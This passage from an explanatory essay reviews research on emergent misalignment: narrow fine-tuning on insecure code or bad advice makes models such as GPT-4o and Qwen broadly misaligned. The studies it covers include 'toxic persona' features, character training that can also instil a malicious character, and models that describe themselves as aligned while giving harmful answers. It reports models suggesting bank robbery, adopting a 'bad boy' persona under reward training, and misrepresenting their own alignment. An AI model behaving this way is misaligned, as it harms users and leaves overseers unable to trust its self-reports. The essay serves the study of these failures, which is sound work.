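| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
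| Qwen3.5 397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

All four models got much worse after training on insecure code, but the two Qwen models also got somewhat worse after training on secure code. Much of the Qwen models' output had stopped making sense. Qwen3's coherence score, on a similar scale, fell from 98.8 to 45.6 after secure code and to 51.2 after insecure code. The GPT-4o result is easier to interpret because its coherence stayed at 95.8 after insecure code while its alignment score fell by 25 points. Costa and Vicente dropped a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because it answered most of the questions with code.

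The rate of bad replies also varies widely. In one 2025 experiment, a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while its replies stayed 99% coherent. By contrast, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that the effect in Qwen2.5 depended on the training method, and that bad replies were rare but covered many subjects.

### Features of a villain

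If fine-tuning selects a character learned in pretraining, the network should contain some sign of that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for one in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first widened the experiment by having GPT-4o write good and bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Training GPT-4o on bad advice about any one subject made it broadly misaligned, while training on good advice did not. For example, after training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

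They then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most on the test questions and added each in turn to the original model's activations to see which ones caused misbehaviour. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text and to role-play jailbreaks. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made GPT-4o answer like a comic-book villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Many of the other strong features related to sarcasm.

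After reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, OpenAI's o3-mini occasionally wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. A reward is just a number, with no villainous text for the model to copy, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on something the model already represented.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned replies up to 62% of the time, and the reverse operation brought misaligned models nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning had weakened other features connected with safety and with being an assistant.

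A small amount of good data reversed the damage. Wang and colleagues retrained the GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 insecure programs, this time on secure ones. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, a single ambiguous reply. Training for the same number of steps on good health advice, which has nothing to do with code, left 0.5% misaligned. The original good behaviour presumably took far more than 120 examples to teach, so by Ebbinghaus's measure of savings, the insecure code had mostly hidden that behaviour without erasing it.

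The recovery wasn't complete. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour stayed above their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The same 6,000 examples had taught both a narrow habit and a change in general character, and later training seems to have reversed the change in character but only part of the habit. A single account of safety training may therefore not be enough.

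### Integration can spread damage

Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's conduct in agentic tests by training it to give good advice. That worked because something in the model connects advising a user with acting on its own. If that connection is the Assistant's character, training on bad advice can worsen the model's conduct in the same way. Training on a narrow set of chats changes behaviour broadly, whether the chats contain good advice on ethical dilemmas or bad advice on car maintenance.

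This is a serious problem for the idea that integrated safety training should last longer. If a model's refusals depend on the Assistant's good character, training on bad car advice could erase both the character and the refusals. Refusals tied to particular words might survive that training, because the car advice doesn't contain those words.

More safety training of the same kind might not help much. In the invented calculation, each flawed program multiplies the odds of a malicious Assistant by 30. If the extra training made a malicious Assistant a thousand times less likely at the start, two more flawed programs would multiply the odds by 900 and cancel nearly all of that reduction.

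Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice, one with safety training and one without. The two became about equally misaligned, so safety training gave no noticeable protection. It did help in reinforcement learning, where reasoning models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. The researchers suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own replies, because a model that seldom misbehaves produces little misbehaviour for the reward to strengthen.

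These comparisons were between some safety training and none, so they don't show whether training with reasons protects a model better than training without them. To test this directly, researchers could take Nguyen and colleagues' models, which learned from the same prompts with and without reasons, train both on bad medical advice, and see which got worse in unrelated conversations. The psychology doesn't clearly predict the result, because understanding the reasons might help a model treat the bad advice as an exception or draw a wider conclusion from it.

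The comparison between requested and unrequested insecure code suggests a different kind of protection. What a model learns from a bad example depends on what the example implies about the Assistant, and a developer can change that implication by changing the prompt. This protection seems harder to set up in advance. Jose and Stastny tried, using documents that presented reward hacking as helpful, but their model still became more misaligned when it learned to cheat.

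A company can't always rewrite the prompts, because it may not know which of its examples are bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong or 75% of the code was insecure. The toxic persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad, though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. So the feature could give early warning, at least for a kind of misalignment that researchers already know how to look for.

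### Training the character itself

If character matters this much, it may help to train it directly. Anthropic says that training on richer descriptions of Claude's overall character is among its most effective alignment training. Companies rarely publish their full methods, but Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released one that anyone can use. They trained three small chat models to take on each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice.

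For each character, Maiya and colleagues wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model played the character from these statements, and they used DPO to train the small model to prefer the larger model's replies to its own. In the second stage, the small model produced 10,000 reflections on its own character, such as an imagined encyclopedia entry, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. They then fine-tuned it on these texts, hoping to fill in details the original statements had left out.

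They tested how well the models stayed in character in two ways. In the first, they told the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves, and a separate classifier tried to identify the character from the reply. Models given only a system prompt describing their character often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. The trained models stayed in character best on average.

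In the second test, the original model answered a question in its normal voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user said "Tell me more". These are the classifier's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high when it finds most examples of each character and makes few false identifications:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
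| Both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Writing about itself evidently helped each model stay in character after an opening in the wrong voice. Recovering from a harmful opening is a similar problem, and Qi and colleagues needed special training examples to address it. Maiya and colleagues describe no such examples in their training.

The training also changed traits that the statements didn't mention. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly offered a model two traits, had it adopt one without saying which, and used a second model to identify its choice. The loving and ethical characters became less inclined to choose arrogance, although the statements only described what the characters should be like. Training on the malicious character had roughly the opposite effects. We would expect this if the model had learned a whole character instead of a list of traits.

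But the classifier mostly recognised a manner of speaking, and a model can keep its style under pressure without keeping its values. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions of Llama all declined, as the original had, each in its own style. The pressure also came only from prompts, so the tests don't show whether a trained character would survive training on 6,000 pieces of bad advice. All the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and other models did most of the judging. The method also doesn't guarantee safety, since the same steps were used to train a malicious character.

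### Does "persona" explain anything?

A sceptic could say that the word "character" only redescribes the data. If we infer a villainous character from villainous replies, we can't then use that character to explain those replies.

The best answer is to find the persona before the model becomes misaligned, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) does. It identifies a set of persona directions in the original model, then tests whether they help cause the later misalignment, using random directions as a control. It also tries to separate persona from style. This is much stronger evidence than a feature that researchers find in a model they already know is misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's activations on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers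 would be afterwards. This shows that the outcome depends partly on what the model had already learned, though not that a character is responsible.

Other results are evidence against the idea that the models simply switch to an evil character. Costa and Vicente had models answer a questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave the highest or lowest rating 73% of the time, compared with 19% before training and 48% after training on secure code. When the original models played openly toxic characters, they gave low ratings to care and fairness, but most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly. Costa and Vicente propose that training on insecure code also damages a model's ability to keep characters apart.

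To look for this damage inside Qwen3, they gave it 1,000 personas and measured how many directions the resulting activations varied along:

$$PR=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the amount of variation along direction $i$. The result is 10 if ten directions share the variation equally, and 1 if one direction has all of it. Moving every persona equally far towards villainy would leave the number unchanged. In the last layer, it fell 10.5% after training on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after training on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the difference was only about half a percentage point, and there was one training run for each kind of code. This is suggestive evidence of damage, and it doesn't rule out a change of character as well.

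Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant's character explains everything a model does. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a harmless task and a plan to poison a city's water. When the model continued the user's text, the coin landed on the harmless task 88% of the time and on the poisoning plan 1% of the time. The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's part. The pretrained version showed no such preference. Whether we call this a leaking persona or well-integrated safety training, it affected text very unlike the chats the model had trained on.

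The strongest objection is that some behaviours change independently, when a single character should make them change together. Wang and colleagues found that different kinds of bad advice led to different mixtures of misbehaviour. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found an even clearer split after training Qwen 2.5 32B on six narrow datasets. They asked each model 350 questions ten times, then asked it whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better.

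Three of the models were trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. For 87% to 93% of the questions, at least one of their ten answers was harmful, and they chose the misaligned description 96% to 100% of the time. The other three were trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice. They gave at least one harmful answer to 65%, 92% and 97% of the questions respectively, yet chose the aligned description every time. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from two, it recognised 97% of its harmless answers but only 14% of its most harmful ones.

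If the single-character explanation allows for villains who think well of themselves or lie, it fits both a model that admits to being misaligned and one that denies it, so it doesn't predict much about what a model will say. Weckauff and colleagues also found, in a preliminary analysis, that harmful behaviour and self-description depended on nearly unrelated directions in the activations. That points more to a loose group of traits that training can change separately than to a single character. A company that checked these six models by asking what kind of AI they were would have cleared three of them.
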